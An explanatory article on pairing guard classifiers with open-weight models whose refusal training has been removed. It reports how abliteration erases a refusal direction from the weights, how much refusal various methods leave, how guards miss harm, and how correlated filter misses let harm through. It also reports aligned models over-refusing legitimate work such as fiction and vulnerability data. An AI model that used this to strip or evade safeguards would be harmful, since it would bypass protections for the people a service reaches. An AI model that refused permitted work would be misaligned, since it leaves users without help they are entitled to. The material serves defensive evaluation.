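# Guard classifiers around open-weight language models whose safety training has been removed

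## What is removed, what is added, and who combines them

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developers of the major open families, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, usually train their models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them. Other people then remove this refusal behavior and share the altered copies, mostly under the label "uncensored". Someone who wants to build a service on such a copy, but doesn't want it to explain how to make explosives, can place one classifier in front of the model to check requests and another behind it to check answers. How well these classifiers replace the model's own refusals depends partly on what the refusal behavior was.

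### Refusal as a trained habit

A language model gets most of its knowledge and skill from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. They teach refusal partly through examples. Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin series of uncensored models, explains in *Uncensored Models* that a question-and-answer dataset that includes refusals teaches a model when to refuse and how to word the refusal. Developers also use preference training, which shifts the model toward the answers that raters prefer. The aligned model is the model as its developer released it, with this training intact. A stripped model is one whose trained refusals somebody has removed.

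One way to remove a model's refusals came from research into how refusal works. As a model processes text, it represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the arrows for harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models and found that refusal in each model depended on a single direction. When they erased the part of the arrow that lay along this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. A Gemma model, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

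Abliteration makes the erasure permanent by editing the weights so that the model can no longer represent the refusal direction. According to *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026), a developer known as FailSpy coined the word from "ablation" and "obliteration". The edit needs no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues put its cost at under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

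Treating refusal as a single direction is probably a simplification. Newer methods remove several directions, or optimise the edit against a target without using directions at all. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, ran several methods on ten models and found that the amount of refusal left over varied considerably with the model and the method. One edit of Gemma 4 31B left it refusing about as often as before. A model may therefore have "abliterated" in its name even if the edit failed to remove its refusals.

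The other main way to make a model stop refusing is further training, either on conversations from which the refusals have been deleted or on conversations that contain harmful answers. Some models advertised as uncensored never learned to refuse, because their makers started from a model without safety training and used filtered data. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested about a dozen models made by each method on 55 harmful prompts. Models made by further training answered 78% of the prompts without a refusal phrase, against 21% for the models they came from. For abliterated models the figures were 68% and 13%. Searching for stock phrases is a crude measure, since an answer can avoid "I cannot" and still be useless, but the gap is too wide for such answers to explain all of it.

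The edit leaves nearly all of a model's other abilities intact. Arditi and colleagues compared the largest model in each of five families before and after the edit. Scores changed by at most 1.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by at most 1.5 on grade-school mathematics. Only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, did all five models score lower, by 1.0 to 3.5 points; its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models learn to refuse. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU changes of at most 2.1 points in six models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Young also found small losses for most edited models, but one variant of Gemma 4 31B lost 53 points on a coding test.

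*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) more directly separates a model's habit of refusing from its skill at the task. The researchers needed insecure code to train vulnerability detectors, so they asked three sizes of a Qwen coding model to rewrite safe Python code so that it contained a database flaw. The 14-billion-parameter model refused every time. After abliteration, models of all three sizes hardly ever refused, and the 14-billion model produced the flaw in 88 to 97% of cases. The 3-billion model, which had almost never refused even before abliteration, produced it in 25 to 48%. Removing refusal let the models use the skill they already had without adding to it.

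This fits a finding by Zhao and colleagues, cited in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model stripped of its safety training may still represent a request as harmful but no longer refuse it. Arditi and colleagues, however, allow that the direction they identified could represent "harm" or "danger" just as well as refusal. Training on harmful answers differs from the other methods. Lin and colleagues describe its purpose as improving a model's ability to produce malicious content, so it can add new abilities as well as remove refusals.

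### The guard and where it sits

A guard is a separate classifier that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. The generator is the model that writes the answers. An input filter is a guard that checks the request before it reaches the generator, and an output filter is a guard that checks the answer before it reaches the user. If either returns "unsafe", the service can block the exchange or send a stock reply.

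Most current guards are language models. An early and influential one is Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built at Meta from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They labelled about 14,000 requests and answers, trained the model on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. Its input is a list of prohibited categories with a description of each, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's, the conversation, and the format in which to reply. The first word of its output is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories violated.

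Inan and colleagues use an example to show why checking prompts and checking responses are separate tasks. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is a safe question, but the reply recommends stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe under the category for criminal planning. An input filter alone would have let the exchange through, while an output filter would have caught the reply, but only after the generator had written it.

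The label comes with a number. Before a language model emits a word it assigns a score to every word it might emit, and the guard's confidence comes from the scores of the two label words. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual formula, which for two labels is

$$p(\text{unsafe})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

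where $z$ is the score of each word. If "unsafe" scores two units higher than "safe", the guard is 88% confident that the text is unsafe. Designs differ in detail. The developers of *Granite Guardian* (2024), whose label words are "Yes" and "No", add up the probabilities of all the likely spellings of each. The operator picks a threshold, say 50%, and blocks whatever scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harm and also blocks more harmless text.

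That only works as intended if the number means what it appears to mean. A guard is well calibrated if, among all the cases where it is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the guard's decisions into bins by confidence and takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct decisions, then averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to the decisions in it:

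$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of decisions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of decisions. Liu and colleagues measured nine guards on twelve datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on requests, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on answers, from MD-Judge; they regard anything above 10% as poor. The guards tended to be overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned confidence above 90% to most of their verdicts on one set of requests. On requests disguised to get past safeguards, WildGuard distinguished harmful from harmless well, but its ECE reached 34.9%.

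A guard classifier can evidently label content accurately and still give unreliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports this problem in both WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard, so it has persisted for two years. If nearly every score is close to 0 or 100%, an operator who moves the threshold within the middle range will change very few verdicts.

### The case for combining them, and the case against

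Companies that serve closed models through their own interface usually build filters into the service. Developers who work with open models have to assemble their own, as François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety. This is true even when the open model is aligned, but the filters have to catch more when its safety training has been removed.

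On the card (documentation page) for Dolphin 2.2 70B on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Hartford warns that the model will comply with unethical requests and advises users to "implement your own alignment layer before exposing the model as a service". Hartford does not specify what that layer should be, but a guard is the obvious candidate. This advice is absent from the card for a later model in the series, Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*. There, the makers tell the owner "You decide the alignment" and recommend doing so through the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation. A system prompt steers the generator but does not check its output.

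The main argument for combining a guard with a model whose safety training has been removed is that whoever runs the model can decide what it may do. Hartford holds that no single set of values suits every country, party and religion, and that software on a person's own computer should do what its owner asks. He also holds that people can add the alignment they choose only to a model that has none. Cognitive Computations argues that a business renting a closed model gets a one-size-fits-all alignment that the provider can change. With a guard like Llama Guard, the policy is a text that the operator can edit. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to judge only by the categories in its instructions, so a service for pharmacists could, in principle, drop the category on controlled substances and keep the other five.

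The other argument is that aligned models refuse some legitimate work. Hartford's example is a novelist writing murderous characters. Carleo and colleagues needed flawed code for a defensive purpose and got none from the aligned 14-billion-parameter model. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 uncensored models whose makers describe them as intended for coding, medical advice or offensive security, fields where ordinary questions touch on sensitive knowledge. Offensive security includes authorised testing of one's own systems, but also plain hacking. Criminal courts, whose files routinely describe violence, are another possible example.

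However, the operator has given up one of two defences. If a harmful request slips past the input filter, an aligned model is trained to refuse it, but a stripped model will probably answer, leaving only the output filter to block the response. If the same guard checks both requests and answers, whatever misled it about the request may mislead it about the answer too. François and colleagues treat safety largely as a property of the whole system, but they still call the safety of the underlying model crucial. Hartford concedes much of this, writing that for popular public services it is "unarguably a good thing" to resist dangerous questions.

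The refusal training that is removed was an imperfect defence. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found that unmodified models complied with 18.8% of unsafe requests, against 74.1% for modified ones. Liu and colleagues note that a guard, unlike refusal training, can keep working after an attacker's prompts have bypassed the generator's refusals.

But a guard has that strength around an aligned model too, so Hartford's argument from composition is weaker than it looks. An operator can use a guard to enforce any policy stricter than the aligned model's own. Removing the safety training is necessary only if the policy is looser in some respect, and it adds only the answers the aligned model would have withheld. A novelist's tool or a security laboratory may need exactly those answers, but in a general chatbot they are mostly the ones the guard is meant to block.

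### Who runs stripped models

The supply is large. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and counts 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies that other people had repackaged, mostly to run on ordinary computers. Output grew from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after an automated removal tool appeared in late 2025. (Lin and colleagues, a year earlier, arrived at 11,598 uncensored models, but three quarters of those were compressed copies and some had never had safety training.)

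On GitHub, a site for sharing software, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools 16%. Models from the Dolphin family powered 30%. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous.

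The 25% figure is rough because a language model did the sorting and nobody checked its work against human judgement. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 GitHub applications built on uncensored models. The reviewers judged only 14 of them malicious, about 6%, even though they counted erotic role-play and storytelling as malicious. The two studies searched with different terms at different times, so the true share could differ noticeably from either figure. In both studies, most of the applications were not explicitly malicious, and a guard would be sensible for many of those.

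The number of applications that run a guard is unknown. 10a Labs gives no count. Lin and colleagues recommend guards as a countermeasure and name several, but do not report how many of the applications they studied use one.

A guard works only where the operator controls the serving, so for many of these models the question hardly arises. The guard is a separate program that the server calls before and after the generator, and anyone who has the weights can run the generator without it. Sokhansanj notes that locally run models have no single provider through which to enforce a policy. More than half of the models in that study came in a format meant for consumer hardware, and Lin and colleagues describe most of their 229 GitHub applications as tools for people to host themselves. They also identified 52 web applications built on uncensored models. Users of these applications send text to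 someone else's server instead of running the model themselves, so an operator who wants a guard can pass every request and answer through it.

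## Deciding what "restored safety" means and how accurate the guard must be

An operator who puts a guard around a stripped model has to decide what "as safe as before" means, because the phrase has more than one meaning and the accuracy the guard needs differs a great deal between them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a procedure in which the developer states in writing what the safeguards must prevent, against whom and on what assumptions, before collecting evidence. Since no guard catches everything, the requirement for a guarded model needs to include a figure for how much the guard may miss.

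### Three standards and a ceiling

The easiest standard to meet, here called the bare-model standard, is that the stripped model with its guard should let through no more harm than the aligned model without one. It suits an operator who would otherwise have run the aligned model without a guard.

The stricter same-guard standard requires that the stripped model behind a guard let through no more harm than the aligned model behind the same guard. Because the guard is the same, any difference in harm comes from the stripping. An operator who is still choosing between the two models should probably make this comparison first.

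Under the fixed-rate standard, the residual harm rate must stay below a set figure, such as 1%, regardless of how other models perform. The residual harm rate is the share of harmful requests for which a harmful answer reaches the user.

Safety engineers treat comparisons and fixed limits as different kinds of argument. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate comparative arguments from risk-based ones in safety cases, which are documents arguing that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. They observe that AI evaluators often fall back on "no worse than baseline" when they have no settled right answers to test against. The baseline may be a system that nobody has certified.

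A comparative standard can weaken when its baseline changes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "boiling frog" dynamic in which each new system is judged against the last and total risk climbs unnoticed. If a developer's current release answered 15% of harmful requests and its next release answered 25%, a guarded stripped model could let through more harm than it does today and still pass both comparative standards. Regulators use comparisons anyway. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers need not publish summaries of their safety documents for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

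The baseline also depends on who is making the requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested Vicuna 7B, a weakly aligned model, on 100 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 7% of them in plain wording, and to 74% after a search program had optimised the wording. The aligned model's refusals give little protection against an attacker who does this, so almost any guard around a stripped model would meet the bare-model standard. Meeting that standard would then be a poor reason to call the system safe.

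A fixed rate avoids these problems, but someone has to choose it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) argues that safeguards keep the expected large-scale harm from a hypothetical assistant below a threshold T. Setting T requires converting qualitative risk levels, perhaps from a developer's own safety framework, into numbers. Small operators seldom have such a framework, so their choice of rate will be partly a judgement call.

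Each standard also needs a limit on false blocks, because a guard that labels everything unsafe would meet all three. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a small Qwen model that seldom refuses on 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Adding an input filter cut the share of harmful prompts answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised refusals of the harmless prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%. A less strict setup blocked only the requests that scored highest and checked the answers to borderline ones. It answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones.

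Neither arrangement is better on both measures, so choosing between them requires a limit on how many such harmless prompts may be refused. An operator who can tolerate refusing at most 5% of them has to use the gentler arrangement. When the researchers tuned both to refuse at most 4%, the gentler one kept only a modest lead, which did not hold up consistently on held-out prompts. Most of the apparent difference between the two designs came from their different thresholds.

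Under the bare-model standard, a natural ceiling on the share of harmless requests refused is the share that the aligned model itself refuses. Under the same-guard standard, it is the share that the aligned model and its guard together refuse or block. If the safety standard is a fixed rate, the ceiling is a second fixed rate.

### How much the guard has to catch

Take the simplest arrangement, a stripped model with an output filter. A harmful request leads to harm only if the generator gives a harmful answer and the guard then labels that answer safe. Write $c$ for the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and $m$ for the miss rate, the share of those answers that the guard labels safe. The residual harm rate is

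$$R = c \times m$$

This is exact as long as $m$ comes from the generator's own harmful answers to the same requests. To meet the bare-model standard, the stripped model's residual rate must not exceed the aligned model's compliance rate:

$$c_{\text{stripped}}\times m \le c_{\text{aligned}}$$

Recall, the share of harmful answers the guard catches, is one minus the miss rate. Rearranging gives the break-even recall:

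$$\text{recall} \ge 1-\frac{c_{\text{aligned}}}{c_{\text{stripped}}}$$

The more that removing safety training raised compliance, the more the guard must catch. A guard that catches half is enough if compliance doubled, but it must catch 90% if compliance rose tenfold.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a compliance rate of 14.5% before abliteration and 55.5% after. The break-even recall is therefore $1-14.5/55.5$, or about 74%. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) reports a guard that misses 30.1% of harmful answers on WildGuardTest. With this guard, the stripped model would have a residual harm rate of $0.555\times0.301$, or 16.7%, which is worse than the aligned model's 14.5% with no guard. The aligned model with the same guard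 would have a rate of about 4.4%, and the stripped model would need a guard with about 92% recall to match it.

The method used to remove safety training also matters. Wuhrmann and colleagues tested a publicly shared abliterated copy of the same model too, and its compliance rate was 82.5%. The table gives the recall a guard needs to meet each standard for both versions.

| Standard | Highest residual harm rate allowed | Recall needed at 55.5% compliance | Recall needed at 82.5% compliance |
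|---|---|---|---|
| Bare aligned model | 14.5% | 74% | 82% |
| Aligned model with the example guard | 4.4% | 92% | 95% |
| Fixed rate of 1% | 1% | 98.2% | 98.8% |

These figures only illustrate the method, because they combine compliance rates from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with a miss rate from WildGuardTest, where other models wrote the answers. Whether the stripped model with its guard meets the bare-model standard depends on which test set the miss rate comes from. On a set of answers to HarmBench requests, the same guard missed only 7.0%. That would put the stripped model's residual rate at 3.9%, far below the bare aligned model's rate.

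Sampling error also matters. The guard missed about 85 of the roughly 280 harmful answers in WildGuardTest, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate of about 25% to 36%. The break-even miss rate of 26% is just inside that interval. The stripped model with the guard is therefore probably worse than the aligned model without one, but a guard exactly at break-even could have produced the same result by chance.

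The result under the same-guard standard is much less sensitive to the test set. If the guard misses the same share of both models' harmful answers, the miss rate cancels, and 55.5/14.5, or 3.8, times as many harmful answers get through from the stripped model as from the aligned one. A better guard doesn't change this ratio, because the aligned model could use it too. The stripped model can match the aligned model only if the guard catches a larger share of the stripped model's harmful answers than of the aligned model's, or if the operator adds some protection that the aligned model would not have.

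For an input filter, the same product is only an approximation, because the guard labels requests, and the ones it misses may be more or less likely than average to get a harmful answer. The approximation was close in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment. The filter missed 22 of the 720 harmful prompts. Without a filter, the model answered 73.2% of all the prompts, so it would be expected to answer about 16 of those 22, and it answered 17.

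Their compliance figure needs correcting, though, because they counted every answer that was not a refusal. When one of them read 40 such answers to harmful prompts, six were harmless. An operator who counts non-refusals as harm will overstate $c$. If the overcount is larger for the stripped model than for the aligned one, the calculated break-even recall will be too high.

### Two filters are worth less than their product

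Operators often run an input filter and an output filter together, hoping that one catches what the other misses. If the input filter misses 20% of harmful exchanges and the output filter misses 30%, then 6% of harmful exchanges (20% × 30%) get past both only if the filters' errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other.

In general, the probability that two events both happen is the product of their probabilities plus their covariance, which measures how far they tend to occur together. For two filters with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, this gives the identity that Alotaibi and Ahmed use for layered safeguards:

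$$m_{\text{both}} = m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent and positive if the filters tend to fail on the same exchanges. With miss rates of 20% and 30%, the square root is about 0.183, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 9.2 percentage points and raises the joint miss rate from 6% to about 15%. The correlation cannot go above 0.76 with these rates. At that point, every exchange that gets past the input filter also gets past the output filter, and the joint miss rate equals the smaller of the two rates, 20%.

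In the worked example, the residual harm rate in the independent case is $0.555\times0.06$, or 3.3%, which would meet the same-guard limit of 4.4%. With a correlation of 0.5, the rate is 8.4%, about twice the limit. Whether the system passes therefore depends on the correlation, which can't be determined from any guard's individual test scores.

There are good reasons to expect the filters' misses to be positively correlated. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that the same input can defeat every layer built from the same model family, and that layers weak in the same language fail together. Their example is Telugu written in Latin letters, which input and output classifiers may both be unable to parse. A single guard that checks both requests and answers has both weaknesses. Some requests are also harder to recognise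 as harmful than others, which is enough to make even two quite different filters miss the same ones.

A filter also does little against harm that is not in the text it reads. In an illustrative model with assumed detection rates, Darapaneni and colleagues add an input classifier to a system facing instructions hidden in retrieved documents. The attack's success rate falls only from 80% to 76%, because the classifier reads the user's request but not the document. Likewise, when a stripped model gives dangerous answers to innocent questions, the joint miss rate of the input and output filters is close to that of the output filter alone.

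The identity describes two filters classifying the same exchange side by side, but a deployed system runs its safeguards in order, and some of them alter the request before the next one receives it. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared estimates built from separately tested safeguards with the measured behaviour of a seven-layer stack. The estimated false refusal rate was 60%, but the measured rate was 83%. The estimates also understated the harm that got through, wherever the data could show a difference. Multiplying component scores is useful for planning, but an operator has to test the whole system before claiming that it meets a standard.

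### The cost to ordinary users

Test sets for guards contain a far higher share of harmful examples than most services' traffic. Suppose a service uses the stripped model and the guard from the worked example, and 1% of its 100,000 requests are harmful. The model gives harmful answers to about 555 of those 1,000 requests. The guard catches about 390 of these answers and lets about 167 through.

The other 99,000 requests are harmless. On WildGuardTest, the guard also labelled 4.9% of harmless answers unsafe. At that rate, it would block about 4,850 answers to these requests, or twelve to thirteen for every harmful answer it catches.

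On WildGuardTest, where one answer in six was harmful, about three quarters of the answers the guard flagged were harmful. The guard is just as accurate in the imagined service, but only about 7% of the answers it flags there are harmful, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. A guard's published F1 is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a service. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and precision falls as harm becomes rarer. An operator needs recall and the false-block rate as separate figures.

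The 4.9% false-positive rate is probably an overestimate for everyday traffic. Many of the safe answers in WildGuardTest respond to prompts that sound harmful, and a guard is less likely to wrongly flag a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. But the rate would have to fall to about 0.4% for the service to block no more harmless answers than harmful ones.

Stripping has one advantage here, which is that the model refuses fewer harmless requests. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that the aligned Llama model refused 3.6% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, and that their abliterated version refused none. If the guard's false blocks were independent of the aligned model's, the two together would reject about 8.3% of harmless requests, against 4.9% for the stripped model with the guard. The 3.6% and 4.9% rates come from different tests. Under the same-guard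 standard, the operator of the stripped model could use this difference to lower the guard's threshold and catch more harm. The gain may be small if the guard is overconfident, because moving the threshold would change few of its verdicts.

The guard also has fewer harmful answers to catch around the aligned model. In the same traffic it would catch about 100 harmful answers and let 44 through, while blocking roughly as many harmless ones. An operator might reasonably decide that a general chatbot on an aligned model does not need so strict a guard, but that choice is much harder to defend with a stripped model.

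### Rare harms and unfamiliar answers

The residual harm rate counts every harmful answer equally, so an insulting joke counts as much as a workable method for making a nerve agent. Suppose a stripped model gives 1,000 harmful answers, of which 990 are minor and 10 give real help with a weapon. One guard misses 8% of each kind. Another misses 7% of the minor answers and all 10 of the dangerous ones. Both let through about 80 answers, so their average miss rates are almost identical, even though the second guard blocks none of the help with weapons.

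*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on misuse should be set in expected harm for this sort of reason. It breaks cyberattacks and biological weapons into scenarios and separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds. A simple version for a guarded model adds up the kinds of harm:

$$H=\sum_k n_k\,c_k\,m_k\,s_k$$

For each kind of request $k$, $n_k$ is the number of requests, $c_k$ the compliance rate, $m_k$ the miss rate and $s_k$ the average harm per answer. If an answer about weapons does a thousand times as much harm as a minor one, the second guard in the example leaves more than eleven times as much expected harm as the first.

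Severity depends on what the generator can do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* starts with an assistant that tests have shown can meaningfully help someone cause harm. A developer whose model cannot give such help can base its safety case on that inability instead. A small stripped model that gets the chemistry wrong may score high on compliance but low on severity.

The break-even recall should also be calculated separately for each kind of harm, because developers may well train their models to refuse most firmly where the stakes are highest. If an aligned model answered 1% of weapons requests and the stripped version answered 50%, the guard would need 98% recall on weapons requests to match the aligned model, even though 74% would be enough on average.

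A low miss rate is hard to establish with a small test set. If a guard catches all ten weapons answers in a test, its true miss rate could still be about one in four, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, an operator needs to test the guard on about 300 harmful answers of that kind, and it must catch all of them.

The remaining difficulty is that a guard's miss rate also depends on the model whose answers it checks. Liu and colleagues scored guards separately on answers from ten models. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 60.0 on answers from Llama 2 and 91.2 on answers from Starling. This difference is too large to ignore, although part of it may reflect the share of each model's answers that were harmful, which affects F1.

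The generator that gives the most stable verdicts differs from guard to guard. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured how often guards changed their verdict on an answer when retrieved documents accompanied the query, using eight generators and 6,795 harmful queries. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 changed their verdicts less often on answers from Gemma 7B than on those from any other generator, while GPT-oss-20B, used as a guard, changed its verdicts most often on Gemma 7B's answers.

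Under the same-guard standard, the gap between the two systems could be smaller or larger than 3.8 times. An aligned model's harmful answers may include warnings or give only part of the information, and a guard could find them harder to spot than a stripped model's plain instructions. The guard would then miss a smaller share of the stripped model's answers, and the gap would be less than 3.8 times. The gap could be larger if the stripped model's answers are unlike anything in the guard's training data. The operator can't tell which is true from the miss rate in a guard's documentation, so they have to collect and label answers from the stripped model itself.

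## How a stripped model's answers differ from the original's

Running the stripped model and the original on the same requests gives the two compliance rates that the break-even formula needs. It also shows changes that a compliance rate leaves out, such as whether answers still carry warnings, how much detail they give and how often they are wrong. Any of these changes could affect what a guard catches.

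### Setting up the comparison

A useful test set mixes harmful, borderline and ordinary requests. Harmful requests, from collections such as HarmBench, show how often the stripped model still refuses. Borderline requests, such as those in XSTest, sound dangerous but are harmless, and they show which useful answers the original withheld or cut short. Ordinary requests, preferably from the service's own traffic, can reveal side effects on tasks that neither version would refuse. For every answer, the operator records whether the model refused, whether the answer is harmful or contains a warning, how long it is and, where a right answer exists, whether it is correct.

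Only the weights should differ between the two runs. Otherwise, an operator may mistake the effects of other differences for effects of the changed weights. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two models with abliterated copies that another developer had published. The Gemma copy came with an outdated chat template, the file that formats a conversation before the model reads it, and this template garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original's template. An earlier pilot had compared versions compressed with different tools, and its main finding did not hold up in a clean comparison.

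One answer per request is too few to measure how often a model refuses, because refusal is partly random. Wuhrmann and colleagues put each request to five aligned models three times. About 8% of the requests drew a refusal or a warning on exactly one of the three tries, and only 6% did so on all three. Refusal rates also vary by language. Llama 3.3 70B refused to translate 13.6% of passages into French and 1.9% of the same passages into German, so a test in English is a poor guide to how a service behaves in other languages.

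The guard under test should not also be the judge that labels answers as harmful. If an operator used WildGuard for both jobs, every harmful answer it missed would count as harmless, and its measured miss rate would be zero. Test requests can have the same flaw. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,111 requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, using Llama Guard to discard any it classified as safe. The set works well for measuring a generator's compliance, but an input filter built on Llama Guard would look almost perfect on it.

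### Why refusal and harm need separate scores

A model can stop refusing without doing what the user asked. It may change the subject, lecture, stay vague or get the facts wrong. In an extreme case, reported in *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) switched off about 50 neurons that influence how a model words its refusals, then gave it 520 harmful prompts. The format of the response changed for 80% of the prompts, but only three answers were harmful, and all three contained disclaimers. The model went on refusing in other words, so someone who searched only for the old refusal phrases could have concluded that it no longer refused.

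Someone building a guard can use the refusal rate to check whether the edit stopped the model from refusing, and the share of harmful answers as the compliance rate $c$.

### How much refusal the edits left

Young's November 2026 study is the largest recent comparison of edited models with their originals. It tested a claim by the developer of a removal method that newer models resist the standard edit. The study covered an older and a newer release from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small), all with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and a pair of smaller Qwen models.

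Young edited every model with three methods that remove estimated refusal directions, and the small pair with a fourth. A fifth method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), doesn't estimate a direction but adjusts the weights until the model's internal response to harmful requests resembles its response to harmless ones. The 42 edited models and the ten originals each answered 972 harmful prompts once, in at most 512 tokens (word fragments), and WildGuard labelled the refusals. The table gives the share of prompts refused.

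| Model | Original | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 3.9–47.4% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0–74.3% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 45.2–73.8% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 40.4–90.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2% | 3.6–33.5% | 13.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 41.7–68.3% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 | 55.7% | 3.7–32.8% | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0–28.5% | 4.2% |
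| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 12.2–52.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 18.0–73.8% | 18.9% |

Newer models were not consistently harder to strip than older ones. Averaged over the direction-based methods, the newer OLMo kept 36.9 points more refusal than the older one, while the newer Mistral Small kept 1.2 points less. ARA left 34.4 points more refusal in the newer Qwen than in the older one, and 26.0 points less in the newer Gemma. Some results depended on the prompts. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma refused less than the older one on the public prompt sets but slightly more overall, because of 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled.

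Chance also had a large effect. When Young repeated the edits on the two small models with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Young ran each method only once on each larger model, so differences of that size in the table may be due to chance.

An operator therefore has to measure the exact copy that will go into service, because a general figure for "abliterated Qwen" is of little use. The table may also understate how compliant the published copies are. Young tested eight published copies that other people had made from five of these models. Together they refused 6.4% of the harmful prompts. One copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for the most compliant of the study's own versions.

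### How many of the other answers were harmful

Young then had two classifiers judge the answers for harm. The HarmBench classifier labelled 75.1% of the larger edited models' non-refusing answers harmful, and WildGuard, which gives a separate label for harm, labelled 55.8% harmful. For the eight published copies, the figures were 80.5% and 66.7% respectively. No person checked the labels, and neither classifier is known to be accurate on edited models. About two thirds of the non-refusing answers reached the length limit, so the classifiers often judged unfinished text.

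Some models that refused less often also gave fewer harmful answers. After one of the direction-based edits, the newer Gemma refused 40.4% of the harmful prompts and the older one 45.2%. But by the HarmBench classifier's labels, the newer model gave harmful answers to only 31.6% of the prompts, compared with 45.5% for the older one.

The recall a guard needs can depend on which judge labels the answers. When Gemma 4 31B was edited with ARA, its harmful compliance rate rose from 6.9% to 80.9% by the HarmBench classifier's labels, so a guard must catch about 91% of the harmful answers to bring the rate back to the original's. By WildGuard's labels, the rate rose from 1.8% to 65.2%, and the guard must catch about 97%. The second target is imprecise because the original's 1.8% rests on fewer than 20 answers. Even so, a guard that caught only 91% of the answers WildGuard labels harmful would let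 through about three times as many as the unguarded original produced.

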